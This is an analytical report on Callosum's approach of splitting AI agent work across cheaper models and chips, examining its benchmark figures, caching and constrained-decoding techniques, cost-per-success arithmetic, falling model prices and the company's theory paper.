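People still do much better. In *VisualWebArena* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, seven college students tried 230 tasks from across the benchmark and completed 88.7% of them. Their mistakes were often careless, such as putting an item in the shopping cart instead of the wish list. In many shopping tasks, they didn't look through every page for the cheapest or best-reviewed product. An agent doesn't get bored, so it has a good chance of beating people at that kind of search.

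### Why a small model does the zooming

An agent on a shopping site often has to zoom in on part of a page, perhaps to see the pattern on a shirt in a small photograph. This takes little intelligence, because a model only has to identify the right area before ordinary software enlarges it. "You don't need GPT to zoom for you," Bertagnoli said. Deciding whether the shirt matches the customer's description is harder, so Callosum leaves that sort of decision to the larger model.

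He reported that, for zooming and similar visual steps, the small model was 11 times faster and 43 times cheaper than OpenAI's model. These figures are uncertain because the text and charts in Callosum's technical post give different prices and speeds for the zoom step. The cost of a complete task is a better guide to what a customer would save.

| Models | Approximate cost per task | What adding Qwen changed |
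|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.83 | |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen | $0.22 | 3.7 times cheaper, 3 times faster |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.05 | |
| Kimi K2.5 and Qwen | $0.05 | About the same cost, 1.3 times faster |

Callosum claims that Kimi and Qwen together are 18 times cheaper than GPT-5.2 in this test, or about 5 cents compared with 83 cents, allowing for rounding. But Kimi alone also costs about 5 cents, so almost all of the saving comes from replacing GPT-5.2 with Kimi. The pair takes about 23% less time than Kimi alone.

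Adding Qwen to GPT-5.2 does save money by itself, about 61 cents a task. This is the best evidence in either test for Callosum's central idea, because the expensive model stays the same and only the easy steps move to Qwen.

The figures also indicate how much of the work was easy. Suppose that moving the visual steps to Qwen was the only change. If *s* is their share of GPT-5.2's original cost, then:

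1 ÷ 3.7 = (1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ 43

By this calculation, zooming and similar steps must have accounted for about 75% of the cost. The same calculation for time, using the threefold and elevenfold speed-ups, gives 73%. The disputed price of the zoom step barely affects the cost share, which would be 77% if Qwen were only 20 times cheaper.

By the same calculation, the total cost could fall at most about fourfold, because even if the visual steps were free, the customer would still pay for the other quarter of the work. To save more, Callosum would have to find other steps that a cheaper model could do, or replace GPT-5.2 altogether. Many business tasks probably contain a smaller share of easy work than a shopping site full of pictures, so mixing models would save less on them.

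The results with Kimi, which was already cheap, suggest another limit. Moving a step to a small model saves money only if the large model is much more expensive. As good models get cheaper, customers will save less by dividing work between them, although they may still want the extra speed.

Chips played little part in this test. Bertagnoli presented it as an example of choosing models, and compared chip makers in the OOLONG test instead. The savings in this test therefore aren't evidence that using different kinds of chip makes AI cheaper.

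### Newer models have replaced the ones in the tests

The leading models in both tests are now out of date. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, several versions after GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, came out at the start of September, according to *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026). Kimi K2.5 also has a successor, K2.6, which Cerebras offers on its own chips.

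Newer models affect the baselines more than the method. Callosum can add them to its system as they appear, and its cheap models will improve as well. But the ratios in the tests, such as 7 or 18 times cheaper, depend on the prices of particular models, so customers can't assume they still hold. By August, Callosum was advertising a speed comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna instead.

Luna makes it easier to mix models without Callosum. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. OpenAI suggests that a programming team could use Sol to plan a change, then have Luna write the code and run the tests. A customer who follows that advice already sends easy work to a cheaper model while dealing with only one supplier. Callosum's wider choice of models and chips has to save that customer enough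 additional money to justify adding another company.

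## How does the software avoid repeated work and keep outputs in the right format?

Customers can switch to a cheaper model without Callosum's help, but few would want to rewrite the software that runs a model on a chip. Callosum has described two techniques for this software. One selects what to delete when a server's memory fills up, and the other forces a model's requests to its tools into a valid format. Both can save time even with one model on one kind of chip, so neither is evidence for mixing models and chips.

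### What to drop when the cache is full

The steps of an agent's task often begin with long, fixed instructions. If a server still has the KV cache for those instructions, it can skip processing them again and start with the new text. The new prompt has to begin with exactly the same tokens, because the stored results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. Different steps usually have different instructions, so they need separate caches, and a chip may not have enough memory for them all.

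Most servers then apply the "least recently used" (LRU) rule and drop the cache that has gone unused the longest. LRU is the default in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models, and SGLang's *Radix Cache Eviction Policies* recommends it for most workloads. It suits chatbots, because a person who has just sent a message is more likely to send another than someone who stopped an hour ago.

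If all the stored items are the same size, the best rule is to drop the one the server will need furthest in the future. No other rule causes fewer misses, the times when the server needs something it doesn't have. László Bélády, a computer scientist at IBM, published the rule in 1966, and IEEE Computer Society's *Laszlo A. Belady* calls it his best-known work among academics. But a server seldom knows what it will need in the future, as the University of Washington's course notes *Optimal Algorithm* point out.

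Callosum's example is an agent that makes the same six calls in a loop, on a server with room for five caches. Call them A to F. On the first pass every call misses under either rule, because the cache starts out empty. The server first has to drop something when it reaches F. LRU drops A, which the agent needs next. Bélády's rule drops E, because the agent will get back to A, B, C and D first. The second pass then goes like this:

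| Call | LRU | Bélády's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Miss, drops B | Hit |
| B | Miss, drops C | Hit |
| C | Miss, drops D | Hit |
| D | Miss, drops E | Hit |
| E | Miss, drops F | Miss, drops D |
| F | Miss, drops A | Hit |

LRU misses six times and Bélády's rule once. LRU does no better on later passes, because it always drops the cache that the agent is about to use. Bélády's rule settles at one miss in every five calls. If the loop has *n* calls and there is room for only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, LRU misses every time, while Bélády's rule has a long-run miss rate of (*n* − *k*) ÷ (*n* − 1).

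In a loop this regular, the server could get the same result by dropping whatever it used most recently. SGLang's code includes this rule for experiments, but users can't select it from the command line. The rule would work poorly for ordinary conversations, where the most recent user is the most likely to return.

### Using an agent's plan as a forecast

Bélády's rule becomes practical when an agent follows a plan. An agent that always reads an invoice, finds the purchase order, compares the two and fills in a form needs four sets of instructions in a fixed sequence. If Callosum's software divided the task into those steps, it already has the sequence and can signal to the server which set the agent will need last.

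This idea predates Callosum's work. In *KVFlow*, Pan, Patel and colleagues (2025) numbered each agent in a workflow by the fewest steps before it could run again. An agent that has to wait for two others gets one more than the larger of their numbers, or one more than the smaller if it can start after either. When GPU memory runs short, KVFlow first drops text specific to the current task, which the server is unlikely to reuse, and then the instructions of the agents with the highest numbers. It keeps copies of the instructions in the host computer's ordinary memory and loads them back onto the GPU shortly before the agent's turn.

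Callosum reports gains over LRU of up to 2.4 times when prompts dominate the work, but only 20% on a podcast-writing task. A better caching rule saves time when the model reads the prompt (prefill) but not when it generates output (decode), so the gain depends on how much of the total time goes to reading. In the six-call loop, Bélády's rule eventually avoids four-fifths of the reading. With that saving, a task that spent 90% of its time on reading would run about 3.6 times as fast, and one that spent 20% would run about 1.2 times as fast, close to the podcast result.

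Pan and colleagues found the same pattern. In a sequence of ten agents, each with 8,192 tokens of fixed instructions and very short answers, KVFlow was up to 1.83 times as fast as SGLang with a backup cache in the host's memory. Longer answers or shorter instructions reduced the advantage.

KVFlow's largest reported speedup, 2.19 times with many workflows running at once, is largely due to a slow baseline, SGLang with a backup cache. In one of those tests, the backup cache slowed SGLang to 0.57 times its normal speed. KVFlow was at most 1.25 times as fast as SGLang without the backup. On simulated workflows that answered financial questions, with much shorter prompts, it was at most 1.12 times as fast as SGLang without the backup and 1.08 times as fast as SGLang with it.

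### When the plan doesn't help

If all the caches fit in memory, the server has nothing to drop, so the choice of rule makes no difference. In *Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent tasks and gave one rule each agent's return time in advance. With a small cache, 52.3% of prompt tokens were already in memory under that rule, compared with 42.4% under LRU. With a cache twice as large, LRU did slightly better, at 74.9% to 74.3%. Bélády's guarantee doesn't strictly apply here, because agents' prompts differ in size and partly overlap.

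The forecast also has to include which agent will run, as well as when each task will continue. When it included only the timing, the researchers' rule found 39.4% of tokens in the small cache, fewer than LRU, because it kept the caches of agents that the task didn't need yet.

Many agents decide what to do as they go. *Efficient Serving for Dynamic Agent Workflows with Prediction-based KV-Cache Management* (2026) criticizes KVFlow for assuming a fixed order. An agent that tests code, for example, may send it back for a rewrite. The paper's system, PBKV, learns from past runs. On a fact-checking workload, it predicted the next agent correctly 94% of the time and the agent three steps ahead 77% of the time. PBKV cut the average time per task from 190 seconds under LRU to 103. Dropping the caches of finished tasks first, which requires no prediction, reduced the time to 147 seconds, about half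 of the total improvement. With fewer than 60 tasks running at once, the server dropped so little that no rule performed clearly better than the others.

CacheScout, which Zhang, Kim and colleagues built, predicts the order by learning it while the agents run, but it roughly triples the time that vLLM spends on scheduling. On a customer-service workload with plenty of cache, CacheScout could handle only 82–85% as much work as plain vLLM within the same time limits.

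Callosum's long-text system looks like a poor fit for a rule that relies on a fixed plan. Its main model writes code that determines which calls to make, so the full sequence isn't available in advance. The rule suits an invoice process with the same steps every time much better. Callosum also can't apply the rule to a private model, because the model's maker controls the server and its cache.

### What open-source servers already do

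Open-source servers are starting to use some of the same information. *Unified Radix Cache* (2026), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, describes an option that lets an application label its requests by session. SGLang then drops caches that no active session needs before it drops any others. In tests on programming tasks, the wait for the first token was 2.9–16.6% shorter, although the new version also changed other parts of the cache.

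Dynamo, Nvidia's software for coordinating inference across servers, can protect an agent's prompt from deletion for a set time while the agent waits for a tool. Nvidia says priority-based deletion works with SGLang but is still in progress for vLLM. These features use less information than a complete plan, so Callosum's version may still do better on regular tasks.

Extra memory can help far more than a better rule. LMSYS tested 60-turn conversations, with 4,096 new tokens to read and 16 to write in each turn. With host memory and more than 500 GB of external memory added, SGLang found about 98% of the prompt tokens in its cache. It handled 145,500 prompt tokens a second, including the cached ones, compared with 9,400 with GPU memory alone. A customer whose cache keeps overflowing should therefore compare the price of Callosum's service with the price of more memory.

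### Forcing a tool call into valid form

To use a tool, a model writes a request that must follow a particular format. A schema defines that format, including the request's fields and the kind of value each may hold. One missing quotation mark can make the request fail and force the agent to take another step.

Constrained decoding prevents such mistakes while the model is writing. Software turns the schema into a finite state machine, a set of states with rules about which characters may come next and which state each one leads to. Suppose a payment tool accepts only GBP or EUR as the currency. After the opening quotation mark, the next character must be G or E, and after G it must be B. Because models write tokens, which can be several characters long, the software also has to work out which tokens fit each state, which it can do before the model starts.

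At every step, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score. The software then applies a mask that sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so the model can't select them. The model selects one of the remaining tokens, which moves the machine to its next state.

The request will be valid if the model finishes it before reaching the output limit. It may still be wrong. For example, a payment in euros fits the schema even when the invoice is in pounds. The mask can also push the model towards an answer to which it would otherwise have assigned a low probability.

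### Moving the masks onto the AI chip

Some servers handle the masks on the CPU, the host computer's general-purpose processor, while the AI chip runs the model. If 64 requests share a batch, each may be in a different state, so the CPU has to find up to 64 masks before the model can choose the next tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 64 masks contain about 8 million yes-or-no entries, and the work repeats at every step. The AI chip reads the model's weights once for the whole batch, but the CPU may have to find a separate mask for each request, so the chip is idle for a larger share of the time as the batch grows.

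Callosum moved this step onto AWS's Inferentia2 chip. The tables are stored in the chip's own memory, so it can look up a mask quickly without waiting for the CPU. Callosum reports that the step takes 1.7 microseconds for a batch of 64, which is 1,767 times faster than on the CPU. That implies the CPU version took about 3 milliseconds.

The 1,767-fold gain applies only to this small step, which took at most 23% of decode time before the change. The calculation from the shopping test, known as Amdahl's law, gives the largest possible speed-up for decode as a whole:

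1 ÷ (0.77 + 0.23 ÷ 1,767) ≈ 1.3

Removing the step entirely would give almost exactly the same result, because the other 77% of the work would remain. If decode took half of an agent's total time, the whole task would run only about 1.13 times as fast.

Other servers already make tool calls follow a valid format. *Structured Output*, a guide on a personal website, explains that vLLM passes the schema to the XGrammar library, which compiles it and supplies a mask at each step. Nvidia's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)* describes how Dynamo uses the same library. Baseten, which sells inference, prepares its masks in advance and reports a "negligible effect" on speed with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running models.

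Baseten is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible. The server knows the current state before the chip starts calculating the next set of scores, so the CPU can fetch the mask in the meantime. If Callosum's 3-millisecond step accounted for 23% of decode time, the rest took about 10 milliseconds, long enough for the step to finish while the chip was calculating. Callosum's gain would be much smaller against a server that did both jobs at once. The work may be more useful for making Inferentia2 practical for agents, which need reliable tool calls on whatever chip they use.

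### Eight answers from a small model

Callosum also tested whether a small model could match a larger one by answering several times. A vote among eight answers from a 1-billion-parameter model scored 42.27%, compared with about 41% for one answer from an 8-billion-parameter model. Constrained decoding helps with such voting because software can easily compare answers that share a format.

The two methods need roughly the same amount of arithmetic, but the small model reads much less data from memory. At one byte per parameter, the chip reads 1 GB of weights to write the next token of all eight of the small model's answers, compared with 8 GB for the next token of the larger model's single answer. For one user, the small model could finish all eight answers in about an eighth of the time, ignoring the KV caches and assuming answers of similar length. The advantage shrinks on a busy server,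 where many users share each read of the larger model's weights.

The difference in scores is too small to show that the vote is more accurate, because chance alone could move each score by about three percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions. The larger model also had only one attempt. A vote among eight of its answers would probably have scored higher, but would also have cost more. Both methods failed on more than half the questions. Voting works best when errors are occasional, because if a small model usually misreads a question in the same way, the vote selects the wrong answer.

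## How good is the evidence that Callosum makes AI cheaper?

Callosum can probably cut costs for some customers, but its published evidence doesn't show by how much. All three headline comparisons come from the company and leave out details an outsider would need to repeat them. OpenAI has also cut its prices sharply since July, so a figure that was accurate in August may be out of date.

### The headline claims

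| Date | Reported by | Task | Claimed result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Kahn, Hogarth | Complex tasks such as computer use | Twice the accuracy, 7 times the speed, a quarter of the cost | The same workloads on identical hardware |
| August 2026 | AlbionVC | Agents' work in financial services | 4 times faster, 70% lower computing cost, 10% better task success | One frontier model on conventional GPUs |
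| August 2026 | SiliconANGLE | Some inference tasks, not named | 3.7 times faster, with better output | GPT-5.6 Luna |

None of the three includes the number of tasks, the prices, the baseline's settings or the cost of the engineering work. Nobody outside Callosum appears to have repeated the tests.

The February baseline is vague. A model gives nearly the same answers on any chip, so changing the hardware alone couldn't double its accuracy. Callosum must also have changed the models or how they worked together, and a customer can't tell which change lowered the cost. If accuracy doubled, the baseline got at most half the tasks right. In the shopping test, the one computer-use test that Callosum has described in detail, the score rose only from 56% to 66%.

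The financial services claim is the most useful, because it covers cost, speed and success on the same business tasks. But the press release names neither the customer nor the frontier model. "Compute costs" could mean what Callosum spends on chips or what the customer pays, which would include Callosum's profit. The 10% is also ambiguous, because it could mean a rise from, say, 50% to 55% or from 50% to 60%.

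Cerebras's chips alone might explain the higher speed. In August OpenAI previewed a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras at up to 750 tokens a second. Cerebras says that is up to ten times Sol's regular speed, at a higher price. A customer who only wants a fast frontier model can buy one without splitting up any work. The chips don't explain the 70% saving, which most likely comes from using cheaper models.

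The comparison with Luna is about speed, so it provides little evidence about cost. Callosum also promised lower infrastructure costs, but SiliconANGLE's report has no figure for them. Luna would be hard to beat on price, because OpenAI had made it 80% cheaper three weeks earlier.

DCVC reports that Llama-70B on Cerebras was as accurate as GPT-5 in what appears to be the long-text test. That would answer the main doubt about the test, but DCVC gives no scores and is an investor in Callosum.

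Little new evidence has appeared since August. The press release promised news of more customers in the coming months. On 3 November Callosum was still advertising "orders-of-magnitude improvements" on its home page, without benchmark data or customer results. The closest thing to a customer account is the invoice-processing times for Round Treasury, and Callosum supplied those itself.

StackAI, which sells AI agents to businesses, is a rough comparison. Its supplier, Cerebras, says StackAI cut inference costs by up to 20–35% per workflow through routing, or choosing a model for each request. StackAI's customers include claims and compliance teams, whose work may resemble Callosum's financial tasks. Callosum's claimed saving of 70% is at least twice as large, which is possible but needs more evidence than one sentence in a press release.

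### Why the missing details matter

With too few tasks, a better success rate could be luck. Suppose Callosum's system succeeded on 60 of 100 tasks and the baseline on 50 of 100. The margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 14 percentage points either way, so there might be no real improvement. A test would need nearly 400 tasks per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size.

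Luna scored 18 out of 18 in Recruitly's *OpenAI: GPT 5.6 Luna* (2026), a small test of office jobs such as turning a web profile into structured data. A model that fails 15% of the time would still get a perfect score on about one in every 20 such tests.

The baseline's settings can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, when run with the standard software. When OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its long history, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. If Callosum tuned its own system carefully but ran the frontier model on default settings, some of the reported gain would come from the tuning.

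Caching has a similar effect on cost. The agent described earlier reads 210,000 tokens over 20 steps, but only 20,000 of them are new. According to OpenAI's price list, GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, $2.50 per million for tokens it stores in the cache and $0.20 per million for tokens it reads back. The reading therefore costs 42 cents without caching and about 9 cents with perfect caching, which is 79% less. Comparison with a baseline that made poor use of caching could therefore show a saving larger than Callosum's 70% without any change of model or chip.

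The other missing cost is engineering. Callosum says one integration replaces months of work, but a customer would still have to connect its systems, test the results and watch for failures. If this work cost $50,000 and each task became 70 cents cheaper, the customer would need about 71,000 tasks to break even. Recruitly's simple jobs cost about $0.0003 each with Luna, so a customer running a million of them could save at most about $300.

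### Cost per successful task

A cheap attempt is no bargain if it usually fails. A fairer measure divides the cost of each attempt by the success rate:

cost per successful task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

In the financial services claim, the cost per attempt falls to 0.3 of the baseline. If the claimed 10% gain in success is relative, such as a rise from 50% to 55%, the cost per success falls to 0.3 ÷ 1.1, or 0.27 of the baseline. If the gain is 10 percentage points, such as a rise from 50% to 60%, the cost per success falls to 0.3 ÷ 1.2, or 0.25, so the ambiguity makes little difference here.

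It matters much more when failures are expensive. A payment to the wrong supplier costs money to recover, and even a harmless mistake may take an employee ten minutes to fix. If each failure costs *F*, then:

cost per successful task = (cost per attempt + failure rate × *F*) ÷ success rate

The table is based on the assumptions that the baseline costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and that Callosum's system costs 30 cents per attempt. The figures in brackets are fractions of the baseline's cost.

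| Cost of each failure | Baseline, 50% success | Callosum, 55% success | Callosum, 60% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.00 | $0.55 (0.27) | $0.50 (0.25) |
| $1 | $3.00 | $1.36 (0.45) | $1.17 (0.39) |
| $10 | $12.00 | $8.73 (0.73) | $7.17 (0.60) |
| $100 | $102.00 | $82.36 (0.81) | $67.17 (0.66) |

When a failure costs $10, the total saving is between 27% and 40%, even though computing is still 70% cheaper. The better success rate then saves more than the cheaper computing. Raising success to 60% at the old price would save $3.67 per successful task, while cutting the price by 70% at the old success rate would save $1.40.

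A small drop in quality can also cancel a large saving. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while a mixed system costs 30 cents and succeeds 85% of the time. If failed attempts are repeated until one succeeds, the mixed system is cheaper only while each failure does less than about $11.60 of damage. Many mistakes in financial services cost more than that, so the success rate is both the most important and the least clear number in Callosum's August claim.

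### What independent research has found

Researchers have tested both ideas behind Callosum's product: choosing a model for each piece of work and dividing a task among several models. Their results support the general approach, but they also show that simple methods are strong competition for Callosum.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares routing methods on more than 400,000 examples from 21 datasets and 33 models. It confirms that models have different strengths, so a perfect router would do much better than any single model, but real routers fell well short of that. Many methods performed about equally well, and several, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

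*Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) tested a simple method. For each new question, the software finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. When well tuned, the method matched and often beat more complicated routers that had to be trained. A company with good records of its past tasks could build something similar itself.

The routers in these benchmarks mostly send each whole question to a single model. Callosum's software routes the steps of a longer task, so it could do better or worse than those routers.

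The evidence on teams of agents is more mixed. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on four benchmarks, using models from three families. They gave every arrangement the same tools and a similar token budget, so a team couldn't score higher just by doing more work.

The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at the same time, a team with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39–70% lower than a single agent. Teams also tended to help less, or even lower scores, once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks.

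The financial result makes Callosum's claim about financial services more believable, at least for analysis that divides into separate parts. Paying an invoice looks more like the planning task, since an agent has to find the purchase order before it can compare the amounts. But Callosum's blocks don't have to be agents that exchange messages, and a fixed sequence of steps avoids much of the coordination overhead.

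Teams can also use far more tokens. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the cheaper Sonnet 4 doing the searches, beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. But its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many. If a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent and succeeded 1.9 times as often, each success would cost about twice as much at the same price per token. Using cheap models for the extra work could reverse that result, and Callosum's approach makes most sense in that case.

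### Could falling prices erase the saving?

The main objection to Callosum's business is that the large AI labs keep making good models cheaper. A customer may not want to install new software to save 70% if OpenAI will lower its prices anyway.

Model prices have fallen quickly. In July, Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. By late September its successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost $0.10 and $0.50. Over the same period, Sol's price fell from $5 and $30 to $2 and $10. The first cut to Sol's price came on 21 August, the day after Callosum announced its results.

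These cuts could undo most of the August saving. If the unnamed frontier model was GPT-5.6 Sol at its July price, moving to GPT-6 Sol would cut the baseline's cost by 60–67%, assuming both models used the same number of tokens. A Callosum system that still cost 30% of the original baseline would then be only 10–25% cheaper than the new baseline.

Callosum's best reply is that it can use the new models too, and that its savings depend on the price gap between expensive and cheap models, which has grown. Sol cost five times as much as Luna in July and 20 times as much by September. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at $8 and $40, which is 80 times the price of GPT-6 Luna.

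The next table applies this to a company that uses a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month. It assumes a cheap model can handle three-quarters of those tokens, roughly the share of easy work estimated for the shopping test.

| Models and prices | All work on the large model | Three-quarters on Luna | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | $11,000 | $4,400 | $6,600 (60%) |
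| September: GPT-6 Sol and Luna | $4,000 | $1,150 | $2,850 (71%) |
| November: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Luna | $16,000 | $4,150 | $11,850 (74%) |

Although prices have fallen, routing now saves a larger percentage, and a company that always wants the strongest model has more to gain than in July. But a company that is happy with Sol saves less than half as many dollars as before, which leaves less to cover Callosum's fees and the engineering work. Real bills will differ, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results with fewer output tokens.

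DCVC argues that prices aren't falling fast enough to offset the growing number of calls to models. Its example is Proxima, a drug-discovery company that went from 3,000 to 30,000 simulated experiments per run, a tenfold increase. But Luna's input price also fell tenfold between July and September, which would offset that much growth for any work Luna could do. DCVC's argument is stronger for work that needs a frontier model, because frontier model prices have fallen much less.

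Competition from the open-weight models that Callosum relies on may also push its rivals' prices down. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. Callosum benefits when those models improve, but so do customers who never use its software.

The harder problem for Callosum is that every saving in the table comes from using two OpenAI models, and customers can switch between those themselves. When Luna's price fell in July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) moved a demonstration site from one of Google's cheap models to Luna. Salesforce's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models* describes a large company matching models to jobs on its own.

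Choosing the right model still takes work, because a newer one isn't always better. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that both models improved on their predecessors' benchmark scores. OpenAI also claimed that, on its own test of factual accuracy, GPT-6 Luna at higher effort settings matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). But Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) found that the only independent measurement at launch showed no overall gain in ability, and that Luna had got worse.

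A company that switched because of OpenAI's figures might therefore have saved money but lost quality. Callosum could justify its fee by testing each new model on a customer's own tasks before using it.

### A test a buyer could run

A buyer could settle most of these questions in a few weeks. It would start with about 400 real tasks, chosen at random from recent work, and write down what counts as success before running anything. It would then give the same tasks to five systems:

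- the system it uses now, with caching and other settings properly tuned
- a cheap model such as GPT-6 Luna alone
- the cheap model first, with a frontier model taking over when it gets stuck, as Cerebras recommends
- Callosum's full service
- the models that Callosum chose, in the same arrangement, but on ordinary GPUs

The last system shows how much of any saving comes from the chips. The third system matters most for the purchase because it is the cheap alternative a competent programmer could build.

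All five should run in the same week, at the prices the buyer would pay, including OpenAI's half-price batch service for work that can wait. The people who judge the results shouldn't know which system produced them. The buyer should then calculate the cost per successful task, counting all failures, retries and employee time spent fixing mistakes, plus Callosum's full bill.

The buyer can then compare the yearly saving with the cost of installation. If the cheap-model-first system costs 40 cents per successful task and Callosum costs 30, a company with 100,000 tasks a year would save $10,000, which might not pay for a month of an engineer's time. With 10 million tasks a year, it would save $1 million.

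## Does theory show that mixed systems beat uniform ones?

Callosum's founders defend their approach with a general theory as well as test results. When the company launched in February, Akarca said the big labs were betting that one model would dominate. "We think that's wrong and our work proves this," Tech.eu quoted him as saying. The founders shared a paper setting out the theory the same day.

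*The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (Artis, Akarca and Achterberg, 2026) argues that a group working together performs best when its members differ. All three authors work for Callosum. Their simulations support the idea when skill is scarce and the work is varied, but don't prove it. The paper's model also gives every member the same total skill, which describes AI models poorly.

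### How the model works

In this paper an "agent" can be any member of a group, such as a neuron, a worker, a chip or an AI model. The paper's model arranges all possible skills around a circle, with similar skills close together. Each agent has a bell-shaped spread of skill with a centre, μ, and a width, σ. A specialist has a narrow, tall bell and a generalist has a wide, low one. The area under every bell is 1, so an agent can become broader only by getting worse at its speciality.

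A network, *Q*, records which agents work together and how strongly. The group's joint output at each point on the circle is:

*W* = 1ᵀ(*I* + *Q*)*w*

*w* is the list of the agents' individual outputs, *I* represents each agent's own work, *Q* adds the effect of the links, and 1ᵀ sums the results. Without links, *W* is the sum of the individual outputs. If all *N* agents have full-strength links to one another, *W* is *N* times that sum. The links therefore help a uniform group as much as a mixed one.

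Demand is another curve around the same circle, and the group succeeds if *W* is at least as high as demand everywhere. Where *W* falls short, the penalty is the shortfall divided by the group's output at that point, so a group that can do almost none of a necessary task gets a very large penalty. The researchers then use gradient descent, which adjusts the centres and widths in small steps to reduce the total penalty.

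According to the principle, a group becomes more varied as it improves, up to a limit set by the variety of demand. The network determines how far that variety can spread. The same rule is supposed to apply at every level, from the models that do a task to the chips that run them. Artis and colleagues accept that generalists are enough if demand is equal all round the circle, and that identical specialists are best if demand has one narrow peak. They consider both cases unrealistic for large systems.

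### Two specialists or two generalists?

Suppose two agents with no links must supply 0.7 units of output at each of two opposite points on the circle. A specialist with σ = 0.5 supplies 1 ÷ (0.5 × √(2π)), or about 0.80, at its centre. A complete generalist spreads its skill evenly around a circle of length 2π, so it supplies about 0.16 everywhere.

| Pair of agents | Output at the first point | Output at the opposite point | Output halfway between |
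|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, one at each point | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Specialists, both at the first point | 1.60 | almost 0 | 0.01 |
| Complete generalists | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Only the two different specialists meet the demand. No pair of identical agents can supply more than 0.32 at both points, whatever their centre and width. But if the demand were 0.3 all the way round, only the generalists would meet it.

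The specialists win the first case because each agent has just one unit of skill. If each generalist had 2.2 units, the pair would supply 0.7 everywhere. The generalists would then be cheaper if a unit of their skill cost less than about 45% of the price of a specialist unit. The model doesn't include a price for skill, so it can't show which pair a customer should buy.

AI customers face this choice all the time, because a large model is usually better than a small one at nearly everything but costs more. Artis and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't handle agents that differ substantially in overall skill, but Callosum's best result depends on that kind of difference. In the shopping test, the small model only had to be cheaper than GPT-5.2 and good enough at zooming, not better at it, so the theory doesn't explain the saving.

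The paper does answer a related objection, that a general-purpose model might be equally skilled at everything. The objection rests on the fact that neural networks are "universal function approximators", which means that a large enough network can imitate almost any function as closely as required. The paper replies that the theorem doesn't cover the resources needed, and that a network of a given size will learn some functions with far fewer resources than others. This is correct, and it is a good reason to expect a specialised model to beat a general one of the same size, but it doesn't show that the specialised model would beat a general one ten times as large.

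### What the paper proves and what it simulates

The paper's proofs establish some properties of its measure of variety and show that the penalty changes smoothly enough for gradient descent to work. None of them shows that the best group must be a varied one. That conclusion comes from simulations and verbal arguments. The proofs therefore cover much less than Bertagnoli claimed in his conference talk, where he said Callosum had formalised the benefit of mixing and "proved it mathematically". AI Engineer's profile of the company describes the principle more accurately, as a mathematical framework for studying how specialised parts cooperate when resources are limited.

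In the main simulations, the researchers added agents to groups facing eight demands. The best group became more varied as it grew, until its variety levelled off. More varied demands led to more varied groups, with a correlation of 0.90. The researchers also reproduced known patterns from ecology, neuroscience, economics and AI training, such as the benefits of trade between countries that specialise. These results show that the model is flexible and roughly sensible, but they don't test its predictions about AI systems.

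One economic simulation used six workers and 50 random demands. The researchers gradually relaxed a penalty that pulled the workers towards the same speciality. Productivity rose with variety for every demand, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. Part of this result was inevitable, because relaxing a restriction can't make the best available arrangement worse at meeting demand.

Another simulation tested how groups cope when demand changes, but it left out generalists. It compared a uniform pair of specialists at the same point on the circle with a mixed pair on opposite sides. Across 16 demands that moved steadily round the circle, the mixed pair averaged 0.049 and the uniform pair 0.021, where 1 is perfect. By the paper's formulas, two complete generalists would score about 0.2 on a demand with a width of 0.5 and an area of 1, wherever it moved. The comparison with generalists is more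 relevant to AI, because Callosum's main competition is a general-purpose model.

The paper also considers conditions under which the principle would fail. One is a demand for a single operation at a fixed rate, such as the ticking of a computer's clock. Another is a rule that only identical agents may communicate. The paper reasonably argues that large systems rarely face either.

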